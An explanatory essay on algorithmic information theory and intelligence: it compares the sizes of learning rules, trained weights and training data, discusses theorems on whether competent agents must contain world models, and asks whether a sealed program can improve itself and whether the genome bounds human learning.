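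Hutter hoped in 2012 that a variant of MC-AIXI would learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s by trial and error, but a different method succeeded first. In 2015, a DeepMind team that included Veness applied one learning rule, based on a neural network, to 49 Atari games. It reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The team trained a new network for each game, so the same rule produced 49 different agents.

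### Code, data and weights

Large language models make the difference in size easy to see, provided that their developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI did so for OLMo 3, which it released in November 2025. The larger version has 32 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learned from between five and six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The following sizes are rough estimates:

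| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Training code, without general-purpose libraries | A few megabytes |
| Weights, at 16 bits each | 64 gigabytes |
| Training text, at about four bytes per token | Over 20 terabytes |

The learning rule is thousands of times smaller than the trained agent, which is hundreds of times smaller than its training data. The agent's weights can hold only about a tenth of a bit per token, so it can't have memorised most of that data.

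The training bound is useless here, because a program that contains the training text is far longer than one that simply contains the weights. A conditional version says more. Given the text as a free input, the weights are only about as complex as the code and the seed, because anyone could rerun the training. (In practice, the rerun would also need a record of small rounding differences, since parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order.)

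The 64 gigabytes are only an upper limit on the complexity of the weights. Before training, the file was just as large, but a short program could print all its random-looking numbers from the seed, so the file's complexity was perhaps a few thousand bits. After training, engineers can often round each weight to four bits with little loss of quality, which would give a 16-gigabyte program that behaves almost the same. A much shorter program may exist, and no general method could rule it out.

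The facts a model can reproduce set a rough lower limit on how much information it contains. Suppose a model correctly gives the birthdays of a million people when given their names. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the answers contain about 8.5 million bits that the list of names does not. If birthdays follow no hidden pattern, the model must contain at least about a megabyte of information. The same reasoning applies to every arbitrary fact it can reproduce.

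### Competence and knowledge of the world

Knowing birthdays is different from being able to act well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model because the world is its own best model. If he is right, a competent agent could perhaps do without most of this information.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result against this view. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has no settled meaning. Richens and colleagues use it for a table of approximate transition probabilities, each being the chance that a given action in one state leads to another state.

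The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent sees the whole state, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state, then take that action there". A goal's depth is the number of such steps it contains. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

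The table can then be extracted by offering the agent choices. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Pick a state, an action and a possible result.
2. Give the agent an either-or goal. It can try the action $n$ times and get the result at most $k$ times, or try it $n$ times and get the result more than $k$ times. It has to signal its choice with its first move.
3. Repeat with different values of $k$ and find where the choice switches.

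If the agent switches at about $k = 30$ with $n = 100$, the probability must be about 0.3. The agent doesn't have to state any probability, or represent one anywhere in its code. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a true probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 when $n = 101$ and 0.0075 when $n = 10{,}001$. The agent can miss rare events altogether. If $P = 0.001$ and $n = 101$, the permitted error is almost five times $P$, so the agent could be competent without having learned that the event ever happens.

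An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind.

They also tried a version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted probabilities were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

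This gives a lower limit on size, although Richens and colleagues don't state it in terms of $K$. The extraction procedure is the same for every agent and environment of this kind, so the extracted table is at most slightly more complex than the agent:

$$K(\pi) \ge K(\hat{P}) - K(n) - O(1)$$

Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and two actions, and each action leads to one of two states with an arbitrary probability, giving 2,000 unrelated probabilities. An agent whose choices reveal each probability to within 0.05 needs at least about 3.3 bits for each, or 6,600 bits in all. But if a short program generates all 2,000 probabilities, the agent can be simple too, since with unlimited computing time it can consist of that program and a planner. The theorem therefore ties the agent's size to the complexity of its environment and does not imply that general agents are large.

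The result also does not apply to an untrained learning rule, because it requires the agent to do well at each goal from the start. AIXI could not do this before it had any experience. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that a policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Regulation and shared information

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) states a similar idea directly in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. He starts from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that any deterministic policy counts as a model under this theorem, including one that takes the same action in every state.

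Ruffini measures what a world $W$ and a regulator $R$ have in common by the number of bits saved when one program describes both:

$$M(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$$

He calls a regulator good if it makes the world's output simpler. Without a thermostat, a room's temperature follows the weather, and a record of it takes many bits. With one, the temperature moves up and down within a narrow band, and the record is shorter. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in complexity between the two records. Ruffini applies Solomonoff's prior to pairs of programs, and proves that once we have seen the regulated output $x$,

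$$\Pr(W,R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{M(W:R)} \cdot 2^{-\Delta}$$

for some constant $C$. If the regulator removes 1,000 bits of complexity and shares only ten bits with the world, that particular pair has a probability of at most $C \cdot 2^{-990}$. Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large $\Delta$ almost certainly shares a lot of information with the world.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the bound, because there may be very many such pairs. Suppose that $W$ is a machine that plays 1,000 random bits unless someone presses a mute button, and $R$ presses the button. The output becomes a string of zeros, so $\Delta$ is about 1,000. But $R$ is only a few bits long and contains no information about the noise. Each noise machine is extremely improbable, as the theorem requires, but there are about $2^{1000}$ of them, and together they can make up a substantial share of the probability.

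The mute button also shows that a good regulator of a complex world can be simple, because an agent can sometimes control a complicated process by switching it off. If Ruffini's conclusion held, the regulator would have to be complex, since a regulator that shares 1,000 bits with the world must itself have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more. An agent can't control the process this way under the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, where it has to reach any state on request.

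Ruffini warns that a simple output alone is not evidence of shared information, since a simple world and a simple regulator could produce it independently. He also cautions that a "model" in his sense need not reproduce how the world works. An on-off thermostat counts as a model because its settings reflect a few facts about the room, such as that heating raises the temperature.

### Can a sealed program improve itself?

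If a trained agent's extra information comes from outside, a program with no outside contact might seem unable to become more intelligent. In 2023, a Twitter user called Anton argued that no program can improve itself repeatedly, because predicting the world better requires a more complex program, and a program can't print another that is more complex than itself.

The second step is correct up to a constant. If a program $p$ runs without input or randomness and prints a successor $q$, then a few lines that run $p$ also produce $q$, so

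$$K(q) \le K(p) + O(1)$$

The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* rejects the first step. A bad predictor can be very complex, because its description has to include all the particular ways it goes wrong. One commenter imagined a program that stores a hundred measurements of a ball thrown on the Moon and joins them with straight lines. A program containing the equation of a parabola, the starting speed and the Moon's gravity is shorter and predicts better.

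Some commenters defended Anton by assuming that $p$ is already the shortest program with its level of accuracy. Under that assumption, a more accurate program can't be shorter, and $p$ can't print one that is longer by more than the constant. Others replied that the first version of an AI that people write is very unlikely to be the shortest possible, so it could improve without becoming more complex.

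Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed an older form of the argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* in 2008. It holds that a mind has to take in complexity from outside to get better at mathematics, because a program can solve the halting problem only for programs up to about its own complexity. Yudkowsky replies that this limit is only a maximum, and a program may fall far short of it. He would "drop dead of shock" if some machine with 500 internal states solved the halting problem for every machine with up to 50. Taking in random bits would raise a mind's maximum without making it better at mathematics.

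He also imagines a program that runs an artificial evolution with $10^{44}$ organisms and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the program, yet it could be far more capable than any organism present at the start.

A sealed program can't gain arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of a million strangers, and by Legg's lower bound it can't produce a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity well above its own. But it can carry out computations and keep the results, as a short program does when it generates the chess endgame tables. Its complexity barely changes, but it can then play immediately where it previously had to search. Both versions would score the same on Legg and Hutter's measure, but with a time limit on each move, the version with the tables would win.

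Few real systems are sealed off from outside data. A camera that delivers a million bits a second supplies over ten gigabytes a day, so the limit on $K(q)$ rises much faster than most programs could use the information. One commenter on *Contra Anton* added that an agent can keep part of its knowledge outside itself, for example by consulting Wikipedia. The complexity of its code then understates what it can do.

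### The genome as an upper limit

People are the only known example of human-level general intelligence, and their genes limit the size of the learning rule they start with. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. That is about an eightieth the size of OLMo 3's weights.

An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells. Storing even one bit per connection would take 12.5 terabytes, 16,000 times the size of the genome. The genome therefore can't list the connections, and must instead contain something more like a procedure for growing a brain that learns.

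The figure may be much lower than 775 megabytes. The genome contains long repeated sequences, and by one estimate natural selection preserves only about 8% of it, or roughly 60 megabytes. Much of that builds parts of the body other than the brain. But it also includes knowledge that evolution has built in, such as a newborn's ability to suckle, which AIXI would have to learn.

The main objection is that a genome does nothing by itself. It needs an egg cell, a womb and years of upbringing, and each of these could add information. Upbringing is the easiest to account for, because language and schooling are training data. They make the adult more complex without adding to the learning rule.

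The egg cell is a harder case. The genome is a program for the living cell, and 775 megabytes is its length on that machine. To get its length on an ordinary computer, we would have to add an interpreter, made up of a simulation of the chemistry and a description of the cell at the start. The laws of chemistry are short. The cell contains a huge number of molecules, but most are copies of a few thousand kinds whose designs are already in the genome, so the extra information needed to describe it may be small, though nobody has measured it.

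Even if the interpreter is small, the limit applies only to the program's length, not its running time. Simulating every molecule of a growing brain would be far too slow to be useful, and a learning rule that runs fast on ordinary computers might have to be longer than the genome.
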